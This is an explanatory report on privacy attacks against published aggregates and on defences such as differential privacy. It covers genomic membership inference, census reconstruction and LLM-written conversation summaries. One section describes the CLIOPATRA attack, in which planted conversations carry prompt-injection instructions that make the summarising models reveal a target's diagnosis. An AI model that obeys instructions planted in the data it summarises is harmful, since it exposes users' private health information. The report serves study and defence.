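Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to add up hundreds of thousands of such tiny changes. The attacker needs a person's own genetic data and the usual frequencies in a population of similar ancestry. At each position in the genome, the attacker calculates

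D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own frequency of the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the frequency in the wider population and M is the frequency in the group under attack. If P is 0.30, M is 0.31 and the person carries the variant on both copies, then D is 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01. A single position proves nothing. For somebody outside the group, the positive and negative values of D roughly cancel out. For a member they lean towards the positive, because the member's own DNA pulled M closer to Y. The attacker divides the average D by its standard error, and the evidence gets stronger as the number of positions grows.

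The team tested this on real mixtures of DNA from people whose genomes they already had. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the method identified all the contributors it tested for, including some who had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA, and made no false matches. Cutting the number of positions from about 500,000 to 50,000 made little difference. In mixtures of only two people, the method also picked out contributors' relatives, so a parent's DNA could reveal that a child had taken part.

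An attacker who learns that someone is in the group with a disease also learns that person's diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) immediately removed these group frequencies from public websites and said it might let researchers apply for them instead (*Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access*, 2008). At the time, NIH thought people outside research were unlikely to have anyone's detailed genetic data, but it expected that to change.

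Ten years later, NIH restored unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies it supported, but kept limits on those with particular privacy concerns (NIH, 2018). *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018), a post co-written by the director of NIH's genome institute, described how useful such results are for finding variants that may contribute to disease. Homer's method still worked, but after consulting on the risks and benefits, NIH decided in favour of access for most studies.

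Domingo-Ferrer doubts that membership inference is much of a threat in practice, though he writes mainly about attacks on machine-learning models. If the data cover only a sample of the population, somebody who seems to be in the sample can say that the record belongs to a similar person. If the data cover everyone, membership is already known. The first defence works well when the attacker knows only a few facts, such as age, job and postcode. It is much weaker for a genome, which only an identical twin shares.

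He accepts that membership matters when everybody in the data has the same sensitive condition, and an employer can usefully check whether a report covers such a group. Ana's manager learns nothing from finding out that she is in a report on all staff, but would learn that she went to counselling if the report covered only staff who used the counselling service.

The number of figures also matters. Three percentages about counselling users would give an attacker very little to combine, but a hospital that published hourly counts of its patients' phones in every district of a city would provide thousands of figures. Somebody who knew a patient's daily routine could check whether the counts were slightly higher than expected at the places and times in that routine.

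### Group labels that change every week

Some systems attach a group label to each person instead of publishing figures about the group. An advertising system might sort a million web browsers by interest into groups of 1,000 and show websites only the group number. Each browser then has the same number as 999 others, which seems to offer strong protection.

If the system sorts the browsers again every week, a website that recognises returning visitors can record each visitor's sequence of group numbers. After two weeks there are a million possible sequences, as many as there are browsers. After three weeks there are a billion, so if the system assigned groups at random, nearly every browser would have a unique sequence. Two websites that had never shared a name or an email address could then recognise the same visitor by comparing sequences. People's interests change slowly, so in practice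 the group numbers would often repeat and the sequences would take longer to become unique.

Google tested labels of this kind in its Chrome browser in 2021 under the name FLoC, and replaced them the next year with a system called Topics. In 2025 it announced that it would retire Topics too. The same problem can occur inside a company. If a firm gives each employee a new "engagement type" every month and passes the types to another department without names, one employee's sequence of types over a year may match nobody else's, even if each type has hundreds of members every month.

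### Attacking a report before releasing it

The firm now wants to give managers a dashboard with filters for team, age band, office and length of service. The best way to find out what the dashboard reveals is to have an analyst attack it first.

The analyst has to decide who the attacker is. For this dashboard the obvious choice is a team manager, who will use it every week. A report on the firm's website would also need testing against a journalist or a competitor.

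Next, the analyst should use everything the attacker would know. A manager knows every team member's name, age, office and start date, probably knows who is about to retire, and has last year's reports. In the census experiment, using the census list instead of the commercial list with the same tables raised the share of matches that were correct from 41% to 78%. A manager's knowledge of a team is closer to the census list.

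The analyst then lists every total that the manager can get. For each employee, the analyst uses the software to check whether all the totals together are consistent with that person having a flag, and whether they are consistent with that person not having one. If only one is possible, the totals reveal that person's result, however large the groups are. For everyone else, the analyst makes the best guess that the totals allow.

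The score means little without a baseline, which is how well the manager could have guessed without the dashboard. The baseline here is to guess that nobody has a flag. For the 200 people in the teams of ten, the results might look like this.

| | Baseline | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right about | 166 people (83%) | 180 people (90%) |
| Flagged people identified | 0 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| People wrongly named as flagged | 0 | 5 |

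The firm should not release this dashboard. The attack labels 24 people as flagged and is correct for 19 of them, whereas a manager who picked names at random would be correct for one in six. Reporting only that the attack is seven points better than the baseline overall would make the dashboard look fairly safe.

Part of such a gain may come from population inference. To separate that part from the leak, the analyst can apply the leave-one-out test, repeating the attack on totals produced without one employee's data. Abowd and colleagues could not do this for every American because it would have taken too much computing, but it takes little for 200 employees and a few hundred counts.

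Researchers who attack other kinds of release make similar comparisons. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) compares the share of reconstructed records that match real ones with the share that a baseline gets. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) ran 14 attacks on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and on real tables with identifying details removed or altered. They tried the attacks on people whose records were in a release and on similar people whose records were not.

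Most of the attacks' success came from patterns in the population, as the census critics would expect. But two releases that revealed the same amount about people outside the data could differ eightfold in how much they had memorised about the people in it. With some methods, the risk fell mainly on people with unusual records. These were not attacks on published totals, so the figures do not carry over to the firm's dashboard, but the comparison between people inside and outside the data still applies, as does the advice to look beyond the average. The firm's analyst should separately check the risk to the only part-timer in an office and the only person over 60 in a team.

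There is no accepted rule for how large a gain is too large. Abowd and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. Whoever approves the dashboard should choose a limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to set one that the finished product just meets.

A passed test covers only the attacks the analyst tried and the knowledge the analyst gave the attacker. Differential privacy, which adds noise to the figures, can set a limit on disclosure that doesn't depend on either. Without it, the firm has to repeat the test whenever it adds a filter or publishes another breakdown. When the Bureau's team added two sets of tables to the 32 it first used in its census attack, the number of people whose records had only one solution rose by 14.3 million.

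## Adding noise with a provable guarantee

The firm adds enough random noise to every figure before releasing it that no single employee's data can make much difference to what managers see. This limit holds whatever a manager knows or tries. The noise makes the figures less accurate, especially for small groups.

### What the formula says

Let D be the firm's data and D′ the same data without one person's records. M is the procedure that turns the data into a report, including the noise. S is any set of possible reports, such as all those in which Ana's team shows more than three flags. The procedure is differentially private, with a privacy budget of ε (epsilon), if for every such pair of datasets and every S:

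Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, the probability of getting any given kind of report with Ana's data is at most e^ε times the probability without it. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped, so her data cannot make any result less likely by more than the same factor. The constant e is about 2.7, so an epsilon of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, an epsilon of 1 allows about 2.7, and an epsilon of 5 allows about 148. At an epsilon of zero, the report could not depend on anybody's data and would be pure noise.

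Suppose Ana's manager knows every other team member's flag, thinks there is a 17% chance that the model flagged Ana, and then reads a count released with an epsilon of 1. An unflagged Ana adds nothing to the count, just like an absent one, so the factor of 2.7 also limits how much the released count can change the manager's odds that she was flagged. The manager's estimate can rise to 36% at most and fall no lower than 7%. With an epsilon of 5, it could rise to 97%.

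The guarantee is a property of the procedure that produces the report, so nobody can confirm it by looking at the figures. Kifer and colleagues warn that even testing the software can reveal violations but can't prove there are none. Whoever approves the report has to ask for the mathematical argument and for evidence that the code follows it.

### How much noise to add

The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. The firm works out the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data could change the count. Each employee has one flag, so a team's count has a sensitivity of 1. The firm then divides the sensitivity by epsilon to get the scale of the noise. It draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with that scale, adds it to the true count and publishes the sum.

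A Laplace distribution is symmetrical around zero, with a sharp peak there. At a scale of 1, each extra unit of noise in either direction is less likely by a factor of e. Suppose the report shows 5. If the true count is 4, the noise was 1, and if the true count is 3, the noise was 2. Noise of 1 is e times as likely as noise of 2. Ana's flag can change the true count by at most one, so it can change the probability of a published figure by at most a factor of e, as the definition requires for an epsilon of 1.

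At this scale, the chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t), which is about 5% for t = 3. So 19 times in 20, the firm would release a true count of 4 as something between 1 and 7. That range is useless for a team of ten, because the manager could not tell whether most of the team is content or leaving.

At a larger company with the same flag rate, the model flags 170 of 1,000 staff. The noise is no bigger than before, so the published figure will nearly always be between 167 and 173, or 16.7% to 17.3%. That small error is harmless, and the company should worry far more that about 90 of the 170 flags are wrong.

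Totals of money need much more noise than counts. To add noise to the payroll that exposed the sixth engineer, the company must first choose, without looking at the data, a cap on how much any one salary can contribute. With a cap of €150,000 and an epsilon of 1, the noise has a scale of €150,000, so the published total for the six engineers could be €450,000 too high or too low. Nobody could then work out the sixth engineer's €70,000 salary, but readers would also learn little about engineers' pay.

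Noise can also produce impossible figures. A team with no flags would get a negative count half the time, and a manager who sees "−1" may conclude that the software is broken. Changing every negative figure to zero would prevent this, but it would raise the average published count for such teams from zero to half a flag. Kifer and colleagues recommend giving users access to the unadjusted figures, because users can adjust them later but often can't recover them from the adjusted ones.

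They also point out that many systems have had flaws caused by how computers store decimal numbers, or have leaked information through how long a query took. A firm should therefore use established software instead of writing its own. It can safely tell everyone how the noise works, since the protection does not depend on secrecy, and managers need to know the scale of the noise to judge whether a change between reports means anything.

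All this applies to numbers, but a summary written by a language model has no sensitivity value to simply divide by epsilon. Systems such as Urania, which summarises chatbot conversations, therefore add noise before the model writes the summary.

### Spending a budget over many reports

Random noise averages out when the same count is published many times. Suppose the number of flags on a team stays at four all year, and the firm publishes the count every week with fresh noise of scale 1. A manager who averages the 52 figures will nearly always get an answer between 3.6 and 4.4, and so knows that the count is 4.

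To prevent this, the firm has to treat epsilon as a budget that every report uses up. Under the basic rule, the epsilons of separate reports add up. Each report can change the odds by a factor of e^ε, and multiplying the factors is the same as adding the exponents. A yearly budget of 1 spread evenly over 52 weekly reports leaves 1/52 for each, so each needs noise of scale 52. The effect on the company with 170 flags among 1,000 staff depends on how often it reports:

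| Reports a year | Epsilon for each | Scale of the noise | Published figure, 19 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 167 to 173 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 158 to 182 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 12 | 134 to 206 |
| 52 | 1/52 | 52 | 14 to 326 |

A quarterly figure is still good enough for most decisions, whereas a weekly one tells managers almost nothing.

Tighter accounting is possible with a looser form of the definition, which adds a very small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the formula. The noise needed for each report then grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports, not in proportion to it. With a delta of one in a million, a standard version of this method would roughly halve the error in the weekly figures, to about 76 either way, which is still far too much for a count of 170. Delta has to be tiny because a system that gave each of 1,000 employees a one-in-a-thousand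 chance of having their whole record published could meet the definition with a delta of 1/1,000, and would expose one person on average.

Figures in the same report also share the budget, unless they cover different people. Each employee belongs to only one team, so publishing all 20 team counts uses no more of the budget than publishing one. If the firm adds department counts, everyone appears in two figures and the report uses twice as much. Breakdowns by age, office and length of service would each use more. However, adding noise to both department and team counts makes subtraction less accurate. If the firm had added noise of scale 1 to the department's total and the three published team counts, subtraction would give a figure for Team D that was typically off by two or three, and the manager could not tell four flags from one.

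Somebody also has to decide how long each budget lasts. If the firm starts a new budget with an epsilon of 1 every January, an employee who stays for five years has a total epsilon of 5, because managers still have the old reports. Anyone who approves a report with "epsilon = 1" on the cover should ask what period and which other reports that number covers.

### When one person can change more than their own flag

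The calculation so far assumes that removing Ana's data removes at most one flag. This may be false if the firm trained its model on the same staff messages it now analyses. Without Ana's messages, training would have produced a slightly different model, which might flag some of her colleagues differently.

If her messages can change a team's count by three, noise of scale 1 gives that count an epsilon of 3. Her messages might also change the counts of teams she has never worked in, so the firm could no longer assume that publishing all 20 counts has the same epsilon as publishing one. In the worst case, the 20 counts together would have an epsilon of 60. The report would look the same, and the firm would still advertise an epsilon of 1.

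The easiest remedy is to train the model on data from people who are not in the report and then leave it unchanged, although those people may need protection too. The firm could instead train the model under differential privacy, which uses up part of the privacy budget and usually makes the model less accurate. Labels based on rankings, such as Peakon's "severe", raise a similar problem, because one segment's scores help decide whether another is in the top 10%. The firm can solve this by adding noise to each segment's average and then ranking the noisy averages. Anything it does with the noisy averages uses no more of the privacy budget, as long as it does not go back to the original data.

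The same mistake occurs when an organisation counts records instead of people. If the firm reported the number of angry messages in each team, and Ben wrote 40 of them, noise designed to hide one message would not hide Ben. The firm would have to count the people who wrote angry messages, or limit how many messages each person can add to the total.

Facebook made a compromise of this kind when it gave researchers data on the links that people had shared on its platform between January 2017 and August 2019. It protected each action, such as a single like or click, rather than each user. Kifer and colleagues, whose paper Facebook funded, report that the company added enough noise to give 99% of users protection close to a guarantee for the whole person. The most active 1% got less, because the protection weakened as a user's actions added up. Kifer and colleagues defend this as better than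 withholding important data altogether, but add that an organisation which settles for it should not consider its job done.

### When several people share a secret

The definition compares data with and without one person, and applying it twice gives the limit for two people. Removing the first person changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, and removing the second does so again, so removing both changes it by a factor of at most e^(2ε). For k people, the factor is at most e^(kε).

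With an epsilon of 1, three people can change the odds by a factor of 20, and ten people by a factor of about 22,000. So if all ten members of Ana's team plan to leave together for a competitor, the noise does not hide it. A count of ten flags would usually come out between 7 and 13, and the manager would conclude that most of the team is leaving. The guarantee is designed to allow that conclusion. Families have the same problem when one person fills in a form for everyone at the address. An epsilon of 1 for each person is an epsilon of 5 for a household of five.

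Differential privacy researchers call this property "group privacy". It describes how quickly the protection weakens as groups get larger, so the name is confusing because it suggests extra protection for groups. The property is unrelated to the ethical views also called "group privacy", which hold that groups, or people as members of groups, have privacy interests that anonymity does not protect.

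### The 2020 US census

The largest test of the method so far was the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau replaced household swapping with differential privacy after its staff rebuilt individual records from the 2010 tables.

Supporters argue that noise lets an agency publish more data. The older methods are suppression and coarsening, which means merging categories, rounding or giving ranges. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers cosigned, Dwork (2026) argues that these methods worked well for national totals but failed for fine local detail. Dwork helped invent differential privacy and so is not a neutral judge, but some data users agree. North Carolina's state budget office, in its guide for data users (NC OSBM, 2026), also credits noise with making it possible to publish more data for smaller places and populations.

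Critics, including demographers and Native American tribes, complained that the noise distorted the figures most for small places and minorities. The same amount of noise does distort a small count more, relative to its size. Suppose the noise is usually no larger than 15. That is negligible in the total for a town of 5,000 people. But if the town has 12 Native American residents, their noisy count could be anything from −3 to 27, and a tribe or a clinic might be using that count to plan services.

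The Bureau then adjusted its noisy counts to make them consistent with one another and to remove negative numbers. Raising negative counts to zero adds people to the smallest groups. Because the Bureau kept each state's total population exact, the adjustment had to take people away from larger groups. This distortion comes from the adjustment, which Kifer and colleagues warn about, rather than from the noise itself.

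The accuracy complaints arose even though the formal guarantee was weak. For the tables that states use to draw election districts, the Bureau set epsilon at 17.14 for data about people. That guarantee allows one person's data to change the odds of a result by a factor of up to about 28 million. The real protection was probably much better, because an attacker would have to combine a vast number of noisy figures perfectly to get near that limit, but the guarantee alone does not show how much better. Noise also distorts counts most for people who differ from their neighbours, and these people most need its protection.

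### Plans for 2030

The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. But the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, forbids adding noise to any new statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening, with suppression as a last resort. The ban also covers household swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The order does not affect the 2020 figures already published.

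The order's stated main aim is accuracy, and the Bureau's leadership now describes it as a positive shift. Dwork and her cosigners blame politics. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, which objected that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The quotation shows what one group of opponents wanted, but the order does not mention citizenship. Federal law already makes it a crime to publish census data that identifies a person.

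Their post also shows why coarsening may not keep data confidential. Two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company, and the Bureau publishes staff totals only by town and by trade, so every total covers two businesses. Suppose South Bend's two businesses have 28 employees and the two breweries have 32. South Bend's brewery is in both totals, so subtracting one from the other shows that the brewery in the other town, North Bend, has four more employees than South Bend's bottler. If those two are the publicly owned businesses, and another table gives 20 employees for publicly owned firms, they must have 12 and 8. Rounding, which the order allows, would make these answers less exact, but it can also fail if enough tables overlap.

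The ban will probably not help the small groups whose figures were least accurate. The Bureau expects coarsening and suppression to reduce the detail it can publish, especially for small areas and small populations. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) makes the same point about health research. The town's 12 Native American residents, who previously had a wrong number, would have no number or would appear under "other".

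*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders said at a conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), officials also conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data. These statements can both be true, since a product can continue with fewer tables. APDU, an association of data users, reported in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey, had been delayed indefinitely. The Bureau expects to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029.

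Opponents of the 2020 methods have had less success in court. Two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued in September 2025, objecting to the noise and to how the Bureau estimated the number of people in group housing. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because it came too late, and dismissed a new complaint in July for lack of standing. By the time the plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, they had turned to imputation, which means filling in people the census could not reach. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* treats imputation as the only statistical method at issue, so the appeal is unlikely to settle anything about noise.

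As of late 2026, the Census Bureau has not said how it will protect the 2030 data. It plans to publish trial tables in mid-2027 and ask for comments. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would restrict questions about characteristics such as race, so it is also uncertain what data the Bureau will need to protect. The campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted almost 150,000 public comments on the proposal by the November deadline. The Bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027, before the trial tables are due.

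## Checking group summaries written by language models

A language model can read thousands of conversations, group similar ones and describe each group in a sentence or two. These cluster summaries give a reader much more information than a count does, but they can also repeat something that only one person wrote, so whoever approves them has to check the wording as well as the numbers.

Anthropic has the best-documented system of this kind, which it uses to study conversations with its chatbot Claude. It published the design in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

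### From conversations to summaries

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a chain of steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
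3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A more capable model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Its instructions also tell it to leave out private details.
5. Another model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

Suppose a 62-year-old man asks Claude whether a new blood pressure drug could be causing his chest pain. The first model might write that the user asked about side effects of a medication. If enough other people asked similar questions, an analyst would see a group with a title like "Answer questions about medication side effects".

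When a question has a fixed set of answers, the system only counts how often each answer occurs. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 250,000 conversations, that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting.

Tamkin and colleagues used the rating model to test the other steps on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the answers from the first step and in none of the final summaries. These results depend on the rating model's accuracy. It was right about 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the team had made the private ones by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless summaries. The examples are a good test of whether the model detects an address, but a weaker test of whether it detects details that identify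 someone only to a reader who knows them.

These protections apply to research. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that a separate version for safety work can link results back to individual accounts. That version also skips the minimum group sizes and the privacy rating, because its purpose is to find accounts that break the rules. Only a small number of authorised staff can see its results.

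### Why text is harder to check than a count

One employee can change a team's count of flags by at most one, but nobody can say in advance how much one person's conversation might change a summary written by a language model, which could include a name, a diagnosis or a password. Tamkin and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on several layers of precautions and tests instead of differential privacy.

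In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested how often group summaries repeat exact text from the conversations they describe. He planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations by topic and searched the summaries for the planted text. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they repeated planted text in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. None appeared after he dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and blanked out anything that matched a list of patterns. But the list included patterns for the planted text, which made that text easier to catch. Mehta points out that such a filter would miss a description of a developer from a particular town who wrote about their startup on a particular day.

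The leave-one-out test is also harder to run on text. An analyst can remove one person from a count and recount, but testing a summary means rerunning the whole system without that person's conversations, and the wording may change for other reasons. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups. The analyst would need perhaps ten runs with the person's conversations and ten without to see whether a detail appears only when those conversations are included. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so testing one person this way would have cost about $1,000. An analyst could afford that for a few people with unusual conversations but not for everyone.

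A wrong summary can also do harm. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where there is none. Anthropic also warns that the summaries tend to describe conversations in the worst light, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". In manual checks, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their group, but those checks covered questions about topics, not judgements about people's feelings or Claude's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its main post on sharing the data that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations, which are kept secret to protect users.

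### Extracting a diagnosis with planted conversations

A minimum group size protects people by grouping their conversations with those of others. If the minimum is 50 and an attacker wrote 49 of the 50 conversations in a group, only one person other than the attacker is in it.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that the software is likely to group them together. The planted conversations also contain instructions meant to make the system's models reveal what the target wrote, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker then reads the published summaries.

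The team attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 1,000 public chats with artificial medical conversations for 100 targets. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to pick the target's disease from a list. As a baseline, a language model given the same information but no summaries guessed correctly for 22 of the 100 targets.

The team tried the attack with four families of models running the system. A simple attacker searched the summaries for matching words, while a more advanced one used a language model to read them. Both used the baseline guess when the summaries did not help. In another version, the simple attacker answered only when a matching summary named a disease.

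| Models running the system | Simple attacker right | Advanced attacker right | Answered when allowed to abstain | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

With Claude models, the improvement from 22% to 34% looks modest. The last two columns are more worrying because they show that the attacker could identify which of its answers were reliable. It named a disease for 17 people and was right about all of them, whereas the baseline was right about four of the same 17, approximately. As in the census experiment, an average over everyone doesn't show how exposed the people at most risk are.

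The attack works less well on larger datasets because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the target's group. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers were still all correct, whereas guessing would be right about 53% of the time. The 2% figure represents two people out of 100, too few for a precise estimate, but it shows that adding more chats had not removed the risk.

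The team left out the privacy rating at first and tested it separately. The rating model read 163 summaries from which the attacker had correctly extracted a disease. It gave none of them a 1 or a 2, and more than half received the top score of 5. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common details. But a model that sees only the summary cannot judge what a particular reader could add to it. A stranger could learn little from a summary about a man in his sixties with a kidney infection, but the attacker already knew who the man was and needed only the diagnosis.

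These percentages may not apply directly to Anthropic's current system, because the targets were artificial and the Claude version used a small model from 2024 to read the conversations. Newer models may follow planted instructions less often. Kairouz also helped to build Urania, a rival system from Google that performed well in the comparison. Still, the study exposed a gap in the original design. The privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines noted in *Research highlight*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, that Anthropic had overlooked planted data entirely in its 2024 analysis, although researchers had known for decades that k-anonymity was vulnerable to it.

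Desfontaines added that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. But Anthropic had already released some datasets made with the system, and in August 2026 it published the results of studies that outside researchers had designed.

### The August 2026 pilot

Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers saw only the summaries and counts, never the conversations. Before Anthropic published these results, its staff read every cluster summary and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them, depending on the study.

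Anthropic also gave the summaries to a security and privacy lab at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users or otherwise break the stated privacy rules. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

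Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the project has many unrelated users and the link exposed none of them. But the model's instructions, the automatic rating and a human review had all failed to keep the wording out. Similar wording about a small company's private software could have identified the company. Anthropic considers that very unlikely, partly because the studies excluded business accounts. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and to change how the model writes summaries, so that they repeat fewer distinctive phrases.

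The Imperial test is good evidence about what an outsider could learn from only the published results and public information. It is not evidence against the CLIOPATRA study's findings, because the testers started after Anthropic had produced the summaries and could not plant anything in the source data.

### Whether planting conversations is practical

Anthropic considered this attack separately and called it possible, but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic publishes the dates a study covers only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Enough planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the same group and pass automated and human review.

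Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside access changes this, because a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, might learn a study's design in advance and have a reason to attack it. They also argue that an attacker could plant conversations in very large numbers, since Anthropic has reported campaigns on that scale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes "industrial-scale" efforts to copy Claude's abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says new methods have cut the data these campaigns obtain by around 90% to 99%. This reduction makes copying Claude less rewarding, but it does not show that Anthropic could keep planted conversations out of a study.

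Random sampling is probably the strongest of Anthropic's defences. Suppose users had 100 million conversations during the study period, and the system sampled 250,000 of them, or one in 400. An attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to write about 20,000, which is plausible for a network of automated accounts. But the target's conversation also has only a one-in-400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't raise that chance by planting more conversations.

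This makes the attack a poor way to learn about one chosen person, but it would suit someone who had thousands of possible targets and would be satisfied with learning about a few of them. Annamalai and colleagues left attacks on many people at once to future work, so nobody knows how well such attacks would work. Sampling offers no protection when an organisation analyses every conversation.

### What Anthropic does not count as a harm

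Anthropic's privacy rules list four kinds of disclosure to prevent: linking a person to their use of Claude, revealing a sensitive fact about someone, revealing one about the members of a small group, and exposing an organisation's secrets. The rules also list several things that do not count as harms in themselves.

One of these is recovering a suppressed count. In Anthropic's example, the published results for a group of 100 conversations show low frustration in 70% and medium frustration in 29%. The system withholds the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures.

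This exception is reasonable for Claude because the reader has no list of who wrote the 100 conversations. The frustrated user could be anybody who used Claude in that period. But in the firm's Team D, the manager knew all four members, so recovering the count revealed each member's result. An employer that uses a similar system on its own staff should therefore not copy the exception.

Anthropic also doesn't count conclusions about large groups of anonymous users, such as that some are looking for jobs, as privacy harms unless a group is so narrow that membership exposes individuals. It calls such patterns the subject of the research. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had listed the wider risk that results could reveal sensitive information about a community without exposing any one member. The 2026 rules leave such concerns to whoever designs and approves each study, so a study that passes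 the privacy check may still raise them.

### Writing summaries from keywords only

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give text summaries a differential privacy guarantee. The system turns conversations into counts, adds noise to the counts, and only then has a model write the summaries.

Urania first groups similar conversations with a differentially private clustering method, so one conversation can barely shift the groups. It adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes the summary from those keywords without seeing any conversation.

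With a limit of five keywords, one conversation can change at most five counts by one each, which gives the counts a known sensitivity that free text lacks. With an epsilon of 1 for this step, each count gets noise of scale 5. The noise would usually hide a keyword that appears in one conversation, but a keyword that appears in 80 would usually still be detectable. A name or password that is not on the keyword list cannot appear. The list must come from public data or a private selection method, because otherwise the list itself could leak private information.

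The noise removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio with no formal guarantee. At their loosest setting, with a total epsilon of 17 across all steps, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and scored 0.723 for how well it covered the other system's topics. At their strictest, with a total of 5, it produced only 300 groups and scored 0.078. They attribute much of this loss to their clustering method and hope that others will do better. They could not tell which topics had disappeared, a serious gap for anyone looking for rare problems.

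A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's remaining summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because frequent keywords keep a summary focused. But when it scored the two systems separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a worst-case version of Urania, which used the possible diseases as its keyword list. At an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. That is a large improvement, even though an epsilon of 25 formally guarantees almost nothing. At an epsilon of 50, the attacker was right every time with Qwen models and 58% to 71% of the time with the others. Because the protection depends so much on epsilon, buyers need to know its value even when a system is described as differentially private.

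### Urania at a larger scale

Google has since used the system with a much stricter privacy budget. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people asked the chatbot Gemini to create or edit images. It describes about 800 groups, with titles such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing", and leaves out any group with fewer than 50 conversations. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the odds of any result by no more than about 4%.

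Such a small privacy budget can still give useful results because the groups were large, averaging about 2,600 conversations each. Random sampling also helps because it strengthens the privacy guarantee. If a conversation has a one-in-100 chance of entering the sample, an analysis with an epsilon of 1.6 protects it with an effective epsilon of about 0.04.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues write that the guarantee makes it impossible for planted instructions to get the model to reveal sensitive data. Differential privacy limits the risk of a leak but does not eliminate it, though at an epsilon of 0.04 the difference hardly matters for a single conversation. It matters more for a person with many conversations, because the guarantee covers each one separately. Someone with 100 conversations about family photos would have a total epsilon of up to 4.

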